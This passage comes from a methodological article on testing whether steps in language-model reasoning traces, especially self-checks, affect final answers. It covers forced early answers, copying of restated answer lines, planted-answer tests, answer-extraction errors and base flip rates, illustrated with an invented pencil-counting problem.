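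The other way is to put the altered reasoning in an earlier message. Han and colleagues tried this and found that models often attributed the text to the user. Hao and colleagues saw the same with the open-weight models in a small case study. The model attributed the omission of a name to the user's request when the instruction was in the user's message, but wrote that *it* should avoid the name when the same words were in the trace. An experiment that supplies an edited check through the user's message therefore tests how the model responds to someone else's claim that a result is wrong. Models may have learned to treat such claims with more deference, or more suspicion, than their own.

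## What does forcing an early answer measure?

A *forced answer* is the answer a model gives when a researcher truncates its trace and adds words that make it answer without further reasoning.

The added words differ between studies. Bogdan and colleagues append "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a box, the notation models usually use for a mathematical result. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inserts the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, then the opening words of an answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) appends an instruction to stop and answer. All three studies repeat the procedure at several points along the trace, which gives a series of answers.

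Forcing an early answer measures what the model would answer at that point, which can differ from what it would conclude if it continued. Suppose a researcher cuts the pencil trace after line 1, where the model has worked out 408. The model may answer 408 if forced to stop there, even though it would almost always go on to subtract 9 and answer 399.

*Drop the Act* defines a *commitment point*, after which the correct answer can already be extracted, and calls all later steps "performative". The paper notes that this only measures whether the model keeps writing once its answer is recoverable, not whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. The label still suits verification steps poorly, since even a sound check of a correct result will usually count as performative.

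### Which steps get the credit

Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers at each sentence and compared the answers at neighbouring positions. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If P(a) is the share of answer a before the sentence and Q(a) its share afterwards, then:

KL divergence = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over all answers a

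Consider a case where 60 of 100 answers forced before a sentence are 399 and 40 are 408, and the split after the sentence is 90 to 10. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. This score measures only how far the answers moved, so it would be the same if 399 were wrong. A check that repairs an error can therefore score the same as one that introduces an error.

Sentences that carry out calculations had the highest scores. This is plausible because a calculation adds a new number to the trace that a forced answer can use immediately. But Bogdan and colleagues point out that earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations the model would do. When they let the model continue from each sentence instead of forcing an answer, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations.

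An invented version of the pencil problem, with a planning sentence added at the start, shows how the two methods come apart:

| Trace cut after | Forced answers of 399 | Free rollouts ending in 399 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 30% | 80% |
| "Find the total, then take off the broken ones" | 30% | 99% |
| 17 × 24 = 408 | 60% | 99% |
| 408 − 9 = 399 | 100% | 100% |
| The Python check and its output | 100% | 100% |

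The plan prevents nearly all the errors in the free rollouts but doesn't improve the forced answers, because the model hasn't computed a result when the researcher stops it. A model with this plan would multiply anyway, so the multiplication adds nothing to accuracy in the free rollouts, though it raises forced accuracy by 30 points. In general, if a necessary step always comes later in the trace, forced accuracy stays low until that step appears, and the earlier steps that led to it look unimportant.

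Forcing an early answer also gives too little credit to the sentence that begins a check. Suppose the model has wrongly written 17 × 24 = 418 and then writes "Wait, let me redo that multiplication". An answer forced right after this sentence will probably still use 418. The forced answer changes when the new product appears, so the calculation gets the credit, although the model might never have redone it without that sentence.

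In one published trace, a model counts the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It starts by allowing four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which makes 20. The correct count is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. A forced answer at that stage would very probably be 20, and it would not show whether the model was about to notice the mistake.

The ranking also provides little evidence about late checks. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces on ten problems and left out every sentence after the point where more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer. Much routine confirmation of a finished result probably comes after that point.

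### Where forced answers work well

Forced answers are better suited to a check that follows a complete result. Suppose the result is wrong before the check in 10 of 100 runs, and the check leads to a repair in half of those. If each forced answer reports the result the model has reached at that point, 90 are right when forced before the check and 95 when forced after any repair. The difference, 5 in 100 runs, is p × d × r from the deletion example.

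Free rollouts could miss this effect altogether. A model that continues from just before the check will usually write the check itself. About 95 rollouts in 100 therefore end correctly whether they start before or after the check, so it appears to add nothing.

Forced answers also measure how much accuracy a user would lose by stopping the model early. For that purpose it doesn't matter what the model would have concluded if it had gone on.

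### Short-lived flips

Datta and colleagues tracked forced answers through the traces of six model configurations (four sizes of Qwen3, and gpt-oss-20B at two reasoning levels). The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved problems with numeric answers, wrote search queries and chose a tool from a fixed set. They report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries, averaged over the datasets, and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

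These averages combine tasks with very different results. Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer at least once in about 80 per cent of the numeric problems, but in only 2 per cent of the tool choices. gpt-oss-20B changed its forced answer in 90 per cent or more of the numeric problems. So "decide early" is an accurate description of tool choice but not of mathematics.

Many of the changes were brief. Datta and colleagues count a *transient answer flip* when the forced answer changes for at most three steps and then returns to its previous value. They report about three per trace for multiple-choice and numeric questions. In their table, the averages are roughly 1 to 2.3 for multiple-choice questions, 3.4 to 5.8 for numeric questions, and below 0.5 for the other two tasks.

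They interpret the brief flips as local instability, caused by small fluctuations in the text, and not as decisions the model made and then reversed. The forced answers alone can't confirm this. Two other explanations fit as well:

- For multiple-choice questions the researchers recorded the option with the highest probability. If two options stand at 51 and 49 per cent, a tiny shift swaps them, and the record shows a complete change of answer.
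- The model may be trying out an alternative. A trace might read "if the broken pencils were replaced, the school would still have 408, but the question says it threw them away". Stopped halfway through, the model may answer 408, though it was only considering that reading.

Datta and colleagues remove the brief flips by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several consecutive steps. On numeric problems, this cuts Qwen3-4B's average number of changes from 7.15 to 1.64. The 760 tokens appear to come from these smoothed series, since the mean of the four task averages is about 756 after smoothing and about 549 before. Smoothing can also erase a real correction. If an answer must hold for three steps, a correction in either of the last two sentences never counts, and checks often come at the end of a trace.

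The best evidence for their conclusion is a test of actual early stopping. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to decide when to stop. On Qwen3-4B, it saved 500 tokens per query and lost less than 2 per cent in accuracy. That is a good trade for anyone paying for the tokens, but the loss is close to that in the deletion example, where removing useful checks lost 3 correct answers in 100.

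### The model can still see the question

A model forced to answer early can use the question as well as the partial trace, and it may solve an easy problem from scratch when it answers. Its answer therefore doesn't show that the trace already contained a conclusion.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *CASE* how much this can matter, although they designed their experiment to make models rely more on their reasoning. They blocked the model's attention to the question while it wrote its answer, leaving the answer options and the trace visible. In the version without retraining, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote its traces in the ordinary way. On a set of easy science questions, its early-answering score rose from 0.029 to 0.266 and its accuracy with the complete trace from 92.2 to 93.4 per cent.

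The ordinary model gave the same answer almost wherever the trace was cut off, because it could work from the question. Without the question, it needed the trace far more often. A low early-answering score can therefore reflect an easy question. A check in such a trace would look useless because almost every step would.

### When a cut breaks the output format

Some prompts ask the model to follow a fixed sequence of steps and put its answer in a special tag. Cutting the sequence off partway may leave the model unable to finish in the required form, and the scoring software then marks the answer wrong because of its format rather than the missing reasoning.

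Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a probable case in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*. They studied systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt, and altered the documents to contradict the facts. Their prompt had Gemini 2.5 Flash work in five steps: state the answer the document implies, state its own answer, compare the two, isolate the premise behind any conflict, and resolve it. The model answered 78.1 per cent of 2,250 questions correctly. When they cut the trace after the second step and forced an answer, accuracy fell to 32.6 per cent.

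That is worse than the 44.7 per cent the model scored with no document and no steps. It is also below the 63.0 per cent it scored with the altered document and an ordinary prompt, so the misleading document can't explain the fall by itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cut interrupted the five-step format before the model could reach the tag for the final answer. If 58 per cent of the outputs had been unreadable and the rest as accurate as before, the score would have been about 32.6 per cent, so a broken format could in principle account for the whole drop.

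It could also account for little of it. After the second step, the trace contains the document's false answer but not the comparison that might have rejected it, so the model may just repeat that answer. A count of unreadable outputs would help to decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues call for such a count in another experiment, where five empty steps of similar length scored only 40.1 per cent without any cut.

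Forced answers also affect tests that plant an error. In the same study, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document completely, then immediately forced an answer. Gemini's accuracy fell to 28.0 per cent, while three Claude models' accuracy changed by only a few per cent in either direction. Gemini may have relied heavily on the inserted sentence, or it might have rejected it if allowed to write one more. Forcing an answer gives the same result in both cases, although the model would have checked what it had written only in the second.

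### The forcing words and the closing marker

Nobody seems to have tested different forcing words on the same traces. The wording probably affects the answer. "Therefore, the final answer is" implies that the reasoning is finished, which may lead the model to repeat the most recent number in the trace. Asking for the most likely option, as Lanham and colleagues did, encourages the model to guess.

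The closing marker moves the model to the part of its output where it normally presents a settled solution. If the researcher leaves the reasoning open, the model may fill in the box and continue with "Wait", so the recorded answer would be only an intermediate thought. If the researcher closes the reasoning but doesn't supply the opening words of an answer, the model may write out further steps in the visible reply, and the forced answer would then contain new reasoning. The marker is also off-policy in most places, because the model would rarely stop reasoning there on its own, for example after line 1 of the pencil trace.

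The nearest evidence comes from changing the prompt that elicits the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 film-review sentences, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. Asking it to break down the sentiment indicators one by one raised the measured necessity of its steps from 11.9 to 20.6 per cent, an increase larger than the five points the study allows for robustness. Accuracy fell from 95 to 76 per cent, so the new prompt had changed the reasoning itself. The result shows that such measures can change with the prompt, but not how much the words used to force an answer would change them on their own.

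### How reliable is early answering?

Wang and colleagues use early answering because, they write, a systematic study found it among the most reliable measures of whether reasoning supports an answer. The results of that study, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), are more mixed than this summary suggests.

Zaman and Srivastava compared the measures on cases where they had reason to know which explanation was faithful. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. For example, one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should say no when asked whether she is a singer. Citing either fact as the explanation is faithful for one copy and unfaithful for the other. A measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher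 score. Guessing gives 0.5.

For early answering, they cut the explanation and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They compared this with several other measures, including *filler tokens*, which replaces the explanation with dots. The results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, were:

| Task | Early answering, Qwen | Early answering, Gemma | Filler tokens, Qwen | Filler tokens, Gemma |
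|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| Analogies | 0.534 | 0.859 | 0.561 | 0.810 |
| Counting objects | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.630 | 0.843 |
| Reasoning over several facts | 0.468 | 0.435 | 0.682 | 0.585 |

In an overall ranking of five measures for written reasoning, based on pairwise comparisons, early answering came second with 18 points, behind filler tokens with 29 and ahead of adding mistakes with 13. Wang and colleagues are therefore right about the ranking, but early answering scored below chance on questions that need several facts, the task that most resembles a multi-step trace. Failed edits to the models' knowledge probably don't explain that result, because the edits worked fairly well on that task. They worked worst on analogies, so the analogy scores deserve less trust.

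A yes-or-no version of the measure, which records only whether the answer changed, did no better than chance on Qwen, with diagnosticity between 0.488 and 0.501 on all four tasks. This is the more serious finding for experiments that count answer flips. If the answer stays the same when each explanation is cut, the measure cannot rank the two. The probability of the answer retains more information.

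Early answering results also depended on how the researchers cut the explanation. The original version cut by character count and often stopped in mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the cut to leave grammatical text, the gap between the two models narrowed on three tasks and widened on analogies. They did not test early answering on larger models, and their main results used short explanations they had constructed themselves. The study therefore gives some support for using early answering, scored by probability, to test whole explanations, but no direct evidence on whether it can measure the contribution of a single check.

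### Controls for forced answers

A control that takes little compute is to append the forcing words to the uncut trace and compare the result with the model's unforced answer. If the two differ more often than two unforced answers would, the forcing words or the software that extracts the answer is causing the difference. Agreement doesn't show that forcing is reliable at earlier cuts, because the model is about to answer at the end of its trace anyway.

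The researcher should also repeat the test with several forcing prompts, including at least one with the closing marker and one without, and report each result separately. If a check seems to add five points under one wording and none under another, the five points are weak evidence about the check. The report should give the share of unreadable outputs as well. A forced score below the model's score with no reasoning at all is a reason to suspect the format. (Cuts between a tool call and its output need particular care, since they leave a request with no reply.)

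The most informative control is to let the model continue freely from the same cut and compare the two sets of answers:

| | Free rollouts mostly right | Free rollouts mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers mostly right | The answer is available at the cut, and later text may only confirm it | Later reasoning leads the model away from a correct answer |
| Forced answers mostly wrong | Later steps complete or correct the answer | The model has no solution at the cut and does not find one |

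When forced answers are wrong and free rollouts are right, a later check may have corrected an error, or the model may just have finished the calculation. The researcher has to read the rollouts to find out which.

Researchers probably skip this comparison mainly because it takes so much compute. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 free rollouts from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace, if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Sampling 100 forced answers of ten tokens each from every sentence would take about 144,000. A study of a single check needs only two positions, immediately before and after the check, so the free rollouts would take a few hundred thousand tokens.

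## Did the edit change the reasoning or only the answer text?

The pencil trace ends with "The check agrees, so the answer is 399", which both reports the check and states the answer. If a researcher changes the line to "so the answer is 398" and the model answers 398, the model may just have copied the last number it read. The edit might have had the same effect in a trace with no check. Leaving the answer line unedited can cause the opposite mistake. The model can copy the right number from that line even if the reasoning above it was changed, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the reasoning.

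A false flip can also arise after the model has finished. Researchers with thousands of outputs use a program to extract the final answer from each one. If the program misreads an edited output, it records a change of answer that never happened.

### Removing the answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied the copying problem with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that come with human-written solutions. The solutions Garcia used end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The model received the question and a complete solution, and only had to give the answer. Garcia compared five conditions:

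- the solution unchanged
- errors in the first third of its steps
- errors in the middle third
- errors in the final third
- the question alone, with no solution

(A diagram in the paper shows a different five, leaving out errors in the first and middle thirds and including the two variations described below, a missing answer line and a wrong one.) To make the errors, Garcia swapped arithmetic operators, raised numbers by one and exchanged words such as "plus" and "minus" in every suitable step of the chosen third. Garcia left the rest of the solution in place.

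Garcia then repeated the test without the answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Solutions | Unchanged | Errors in first third | Errors in middle third | Errors in final third | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line (100 problems) | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% | 6% |
| Without answer line (300 problems) | 96% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92% | 6% |

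With the answer line in place, errors in the final third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, and errors elsewhere did not lower it. Without the answer line, the same kind of error in the final third lowered accuracy by 4 points. The largest loss was 6.3 points, from errors in the middle third, an effect the answer line had hidden. A researcher who tested only with the answer line would overestimate how much the model depends on the last steps of the calculation.

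Garcia describes the drop from a 76-point loss to a 4-point loss as a 19-fold reduction on the same 300 problems, but the tables give the 76-point loss for 100 problems. The p-value of 0.022 applies only to the 4-point loss (18 answers got worse and 6 got better), not to the difference between the two losses. That difference is too large for either detail to overturn it, but the 19-fold figure is less precise than it looks.

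A second experiment, again on 300 problems, combined sound or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. When the answer line was right, Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 100 per cent of the time after sound reasoning and 95 per cent after corrupted reasoning. When it was wrong, the figures were 40 and 2 per cent. Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. But sound reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points when the answer line was wrong, and seemed to raise it by only 5 when the model could copy the right number. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, answering correctly 35.3 per cent of the time after sound reasoning and 4.7 per cent after corrupted reasoning when the answer line was wrong.

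### The conflicting-answer test

In the *conflicting-answer test*, the researcher keeps the reasoning correct and changes only the final answer statement. A model that works from the steps should still give the right answer rather than copy the planted one. Garcia calls the share of cases in which the model gives the planted answer the followed-wrong rate. On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97 to 28 per cent, and its followed-wrong rate was 63 per cent.

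The rate drops in larger models, but it also depends on how the planted line is worded. Garcia used an ordinary wrong answer line in some runs and a stronger version in others:

| Model | Followed an ordinary wrong line | Followed a stronger wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | not reported |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | not reported |
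| Qwen3-8B | not reported | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 48% |

The paper sometimes gives the copying rates for the Qwen 2.5 series as 100, 6 and 1 per cent, but those figures mix the two wordings. With the ordinary line throughout, the rates are 59, 6 and 1 per cent. Garcia treats the 17.5 figure as confounded by the format. At 14 billion parameters the rate ranges from 6 to 48 per cent, so size is a poor predictor of whether a particular model copies.

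The 32B model answered correctly in 94 of 100 conflicting cases and followed the planted answer in one. It could solve 30 per cent of the problems from the question alone, so Garcia analysed the other 70 separately, and the model still followed the planted answer in only 1.4 per cent of them. The claim that the position of an error also stops mattering at 32B has weaker support, because Garcia ran the corruption test at that size only on solutions without an answer line, with no comparison to the original format.

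Other evidence also suggests that large models may copy. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, traces with correct steps but changed end results. The models often adopted the changed result. The sample was very small, and the traces were in the prompt rather than in the model's own turn.

### Garcia's three controls

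Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts reasoning.

The researcher first measures question-only accuracy, which is how often the model is right without the trace. The effect of an edit should be interpreted only if accuracy is significantly higher with the trace, by a paired test, because a model that can answer from the question alone has little need of the trace. On 60 synthetic problems, Phi-3-mini passes, scoring 80 per cent with the solution and 23.3 per cent without it. Qwen 2.5-3B fails because its scores of 18.3 per cent with the solution and 8.3 per cent without it do not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

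The researcher reports where the final answer appears in the traces and whether it is always in the same place.

The researcher corrupts the beginning, middle and end of a solution separately. In the 60 synthetic problems, whose solutions define their quantities early and have no answer line, errors in the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80 to 3.3 per cent, while errors in the final third cut it only to 70 per cent. GSM8K showed the reverse pattern, so a study that corrupted only one position could have reached either conclusion, depending on its problems.

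If the traces do have an answer line, Garcia recommends repeating the whole procedure without it and comparing the results.

Removing the answer line doesn't always remove the answer. In the pencil trace, 399 would still appear in "408 − 9 = 399". Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, avoided this problem by cutting each trace before the answer first appeared, and tested three models of one to three billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 39.9 per cent right with these shortened traces, compared with 10.6 per cent with no trace and 7.6 per cent when the trace kept its correct steps but gave a wrong number as the answer. The model could therefore finish some calculations itself, but did so much less often when there was a number to copy.

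### How far the result extends

Garcia's main experiments use human-written solutions, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently. Garcia tested this on 147 problems that Qwen 2.5-3B had solved itself. The model followed a wrong line added to its own steps in 69 per cent of cases, close to the 63 per cent for human-written ones. This answers the objection for one small model and short solutions, but the result might not hold for long traces, which may state the answer several times.

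Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer traces in *Reasoning that Travels*. They gave weaker models traces written by stronger ones, a tenth at a time, and either forced an answer or let the weaker model continue reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, they looked at cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one got the right answer at some point. With forced answers, 94.5 per cent of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When the weaker model could continue, about 88 per cent came before that point. Copying may therefore explain most of the success with forced answers on such problems, but much less of the success when the model continues reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that rely on knowledge, 64.4 per cent of the first correct forced answers came before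 the trace stated the answer, probably because the models already knew some of the material.

The distinction also matters for Garcia's test, because the model there reads a finished solution and doesn't reason further. That task can be undemanding. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of model-written traces lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The order of the steps presumably mattered when the model wrote them, but a test in which the model only gives an answer at the end can't detect that.

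Garcia also presents one experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but it resembles that method only loosely, because their adding-mistakes test left no later answer line for the model to copy. Such copying is mainly a problem for edits that keep the later text.

All the main runs use temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which yields one answer per problem, so they don't show how often the answer would vary in normal use. The models are open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the work is by a single independent researcher. Garcia has published the code and the individual outputs. Liu's results support the central finding in smaller models, but neither paper includes a comparable test on frontier models.

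### Separating a check from a restated answer

Verification steps are especially prone to this problem because they often end by repeating the answer ("so 399 is right"). Corrupting the whole step changes both the check and the repeated answer.

A researcher can separate the two by varying them independently. Suppose the pencil trace contains an error, with 17 × 24 = 418 in line 1 and 418 − 9 = 409 in line 2. A sound check would expose this, and the check itself doesn't need to mention the final answer. The researcher prepares four versions of the text after line 2 and lets the model continue from each. The percentages are invented:

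| Text after line 2 | Answers of 399 if the model uses the check | Answers of 399 if the model copies |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. So the answer is 399." | 96% | 92% |
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408." | 90% | 15% |
| "So the answer is 399." | 25% | 90% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |

The first row is nearly the same for both models, so an experiment that only compared the complete check with no check would not tell them apart. The effect of checking is the difference between the second row and the last, which is 80 points for one model and 5 for the other. The third row measures copying. (Its sentence doesn't follow from the 409 above it, so the model may react to it as foreign text.)

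Removing the restated answer still leaves the problem of what to put in its place. In one set of runs, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." No verification followed. Phi-3-mini then put a minus sign in front of its answer in 58 of 100 cases, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 94 of 100. A sentence that merely announced a check had wrecked the scores. Three more neutral replacements, tested on 500 problems, gave 75, 61 and 70 per cent accuracy, against 95 per cent with the answer line. A researcher should therefore try several replacements, because a 14-point spread between them could easily exceed the effect of a check. (Whether the replacement is a fair match for the check in length and strength is a separate matter.)

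The words around a number also affect whether the model copies it. Liu added a wrong number at the end of traces that already contained the right answer. When the wrong number followed "the answer is", Qwen2.5-1.5B copied it 89 per cent of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 88 per cent. The rates were 77 and 85 per cent after the correction-like phrase "actually it should be", but only 21 and 34 per cent after "Note:". Many self-corrections use wording like "it should be", so planting a self-correction may test little more than whether the model copies numbers from that kind of sentence. Rewriting the correction as a note with the same number would show how much the wording contributes.

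Adding a wrong conclusion is also a milder test than replacing the right one. In Liu's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B copied the added number only 9.5 per cent of the time. When Garcia replaced the answer line, a model of the same size and series followed the wrong answer in 59 to 100 per cent of cases. The prompts also differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that Liu's traces still contained the right answer, while Garcia's no longer stated it in the final line. Results from inserting a check that gives 398 therefore can't be compared directly with results from changing every 399 to 398.

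Cheng and colleagues located restated answers in the AIME traces by searching for the correct number as a standalone figure. For other tasks, they used a language model to find them. A number search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it also matches the same number where it is an intermediate result or part of the question, so someone should read a sample of the matches.

### How scoring changed Garcia's result

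The 100 per cent figure for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on ignoring minus signs in the scoring. When only exact matches count, the model followed the planted wrong answer in 30 per cent of the 200 cases and got none right. The other 70 per cent of its outputs were the planted answer with a minus sign in front, such as −260 for 260. Garcia counted these as following the wrong answer, which raised the followed-wrong rate to 100 per cent.

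| Solution supplied to Qwen 2.5-7B | Exact match | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer line: correct | 65.5% | 99% |
| No answer line: correct | 32% | 99% |
| Wrong answer line: correct | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong answer line: followed | 30% | 100% |

The choice of scoring changes two conclusions. When answers must match exactly, the model resists the planted answer most of the time, and removing the answer line lowers accuracy by 33.5 points. When the sign is ignored, the model never resists, and removing the line does not lower accuracy. Garcia relies most on the finding that accuracy is zero with a wrong answer line, because it holds under both scoring methods.

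Ignoring the sign seems right here, because 134 of the 136 errors without an answer line were exact sign reversals, and answers such as a number of pencils can't be negative. The rule would be harmful on problems where the sign is part of the answer. Garcia attributes the minus signs to the model, but a program searching for numbers could have read the dash at the start of a list item as a minus sign. Only the raw outputs can show which happened.

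The same fault may affect another of Garcia's results. When a neutral sentence replaced the answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on unchanged solutions fell from 60.6 to 27.3 per cent. Introducing errors in the final third of the solutions then raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Garcia attributes the fall to the loss of the answer line, but sign errors might account for much of it, because 60.6 and 27.3 are close to the exact-match scores of 65.5 and 32 in the table. In that case, corrupting the final steps may have helped by disturbing whatever triggered the minus sign.

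### Why edited outputs are harder to read

Scoring errors would partly cancel if they affected edited and unedited runs equally, but edits tend to make outputs less regular. An unedited pencil run might end "The answer is 399". If a researcher plants 418 and the model rejects it, the run might end "The answer is 399, not 409".

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely used extraction program that looks for a fixed answer phrase and takes the last number after it. Given the second output, it would return 409 and record a flip, even though the model resisted the edit. It also assumes that a full stop marks decimals, so it can misread a German "1.234", which means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four.

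A low extraction failure rate doesn't rule out such errors. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found fewer than 0.1 per cent of GSM8K outputs unreadable. It applied four extraction rules in order, and the last takes the final standalone number in the output. That rule will nearly always find a number, so the low rate shows only that the program returned something.

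Without such a fallback, failure rates vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to read 97.6 per cent of one 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of science questions, but had a failure rate of zero for several other models. An edit that pushed a model out of its usual format could therefore raise its failure rate without changing its answers.

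### What to report besides flips

Equivalent forms should count as the same answer. A strict program may treat 0.5 and 1/2, or "399" and "399 pencils", as different. *TinyV* (2025) lists such cases, including a correct interval that a program could reject because one version has +∞ and the other ∞. The researcher should put both answers into a standard form before comparing them.

The other cases aren't flips either, and each needs its own count. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) uses four categories: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (the model wrote something but the program found no usable answer) and hard failure (a crash, timeout or missing output). Its accuracy figure counts both kinds of failure as incorrect, but a study of edits should not. *GEMS* (2026) also separates readable answers that the program missed from outputs that hit the token limit. A person can recover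 a missed answer, but only a longer run can complete an unfinished output.

Suppose a researcher edits 200 traces and finds 176 unchanged answers, 8 changed answers, 10 unreadable outputs and 6 outputs with no answer. The flip rate among readable answers is 8 in 184, or 4.3 per cent. Across all 200 traces, the rate is 4 per cent if none of the other 16 outputs are counted as changed answers and 12 per cent if all of them are. The researcher should report this range, along with the same counts for unedited runs. If six outputs had no answer after the edit and none lacked one before it, the edit would have affected the model's behaviour, but this would not show that it changed an answer.

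Outputs with several answers deserve particular attention in studies of verification. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its extraction program by hand on 500 responses. The program extracted an answer from 98.7 per cent of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent. In nearly half of the failures, the model had given several contradictory answers. A model that checks its work and changes its answer produces this kind of output, so discarding it would remove some of the most relevant runs.

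Using another language model to extract answers helps with irregular wording but has the same weakness. *LogicSkills* (2026) had GPT-4o audit 100 answers that a model had extracted. GPT-4o flagged five, and a person reviewed those five and ten others. The only clear error occurred when the original model revised part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. The estimated accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent is reassuring, but nobody reviewed the other 85 answers by hand, and traces with many verification steps probably contain more revisions than these did.

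If a model extracts the answers, it should be given only the final output, with no information about whether the trace was edited or what the correct answer is, and it should quote the answer rather than judge whether it is right. Changed answers are usually rare enough for a person to read them all. The researcher should also read a sample of the answers marked unchanged, because the extractor can miss a real change by quoting the old number from a sentence saying it was wrong.

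## How many answers would change with no edit at all?

Some of the answers that change in an editing experiment would have changed without the edit, even if the software reads every answer correctly. The base flip rate measures how many changes to expect from chance.

### Deriving the base flip rate

Suppose that a model continuing from a given prefix gives answer a with probability p(a). Two independent rollouts both give a with probability p(a)², and they agree whenever they give the same answer, whichever answer that is. So:

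base flip rate = 1 − Σ p(a)², summed over all answers a

If the model answers 399 in 70 per cent of rollouts and 408 in the other 30 per cent, two rollouts agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so they disagree 42 per cent of the time. The disagreement rate is 18 per cent for a 90/10 split and about 2 per cent for 99/1. The base flip rate for a set of problems is the average of their disagreement rates, so a rate of 10 per cent on 200 problems could come from 48 problems that split 70/30 and 152 whose answers never vary.

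How often an answer changes with no edit depends heavily on the choice of problems. Bogdan and colleagues used problems that their model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Two complete runs on such a problem give one right answer and one wrong answer in 37.5 to 50 per cent of cases.

The base rate also depends on the number of runs. When answers split 70/30, four runs have a 75 per cent chance of not all agreeing, so a researcher who looks for any change across four edited versions can't compare the result with a base rate from two runs.

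If an edit changes the probabilities from p(a) to q(a), the edited answer differs from an unedited one with probability 1 − Σ p(a)q(a). Starting from the 70/30 split, this gives:

| Answers of 399 after the edit | Flip rate | Difference from the 42% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | −12 points |
| 70% | 42% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | +8 points |
| 30% | 58% | +16 points |
| 0% | 70% | +28 points |

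In the first row, the edit makes the model always answer 399, and the flip rate falls below the base rate, so a researcher who looks only for extra flips would miss a large effect. In the fourth row, the share of 399 falls by 40 points, but the flip rate rises by only 16 points.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, deals with the first problem by measuring the base rate in both conditions and subtracting their average from the flip rate between the conditions. In expectation, the result equals ½ Σ (p(a) − q(a))², which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the first row, it is 30 − (42 + 0)/2 = 9 points. This method requires at least two rollouts per problem with the edit and two without. Ning warns against reading the result as the percentage of questions whose answer changed.

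### Which unedited runs to compare with

The unedited rollouts have to start from the same point in the trace as the edited ones. In the pencil problem, suppose a model answers 399 in 80 per cent of rollouts that start from the question and in 99 per cent of those that start after line 2. The base flip rate is 32 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. If an edit to the check in line 3 flips 10 per cent of answers, it looks harmless compared with complete reruns, but that is five times the base rate for rollouts that start after line 2.

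The model must also write a new ending in both conditions. If the researcher changes `True` to `False` in line 4 and lets the model continue, the model should continue from the unedited `True` in the comparison runs. The original trace is only one of the possible runs from `True`, which is why Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace can't support causal claims about a model's reasoning.

### Keeping only the traces that were right

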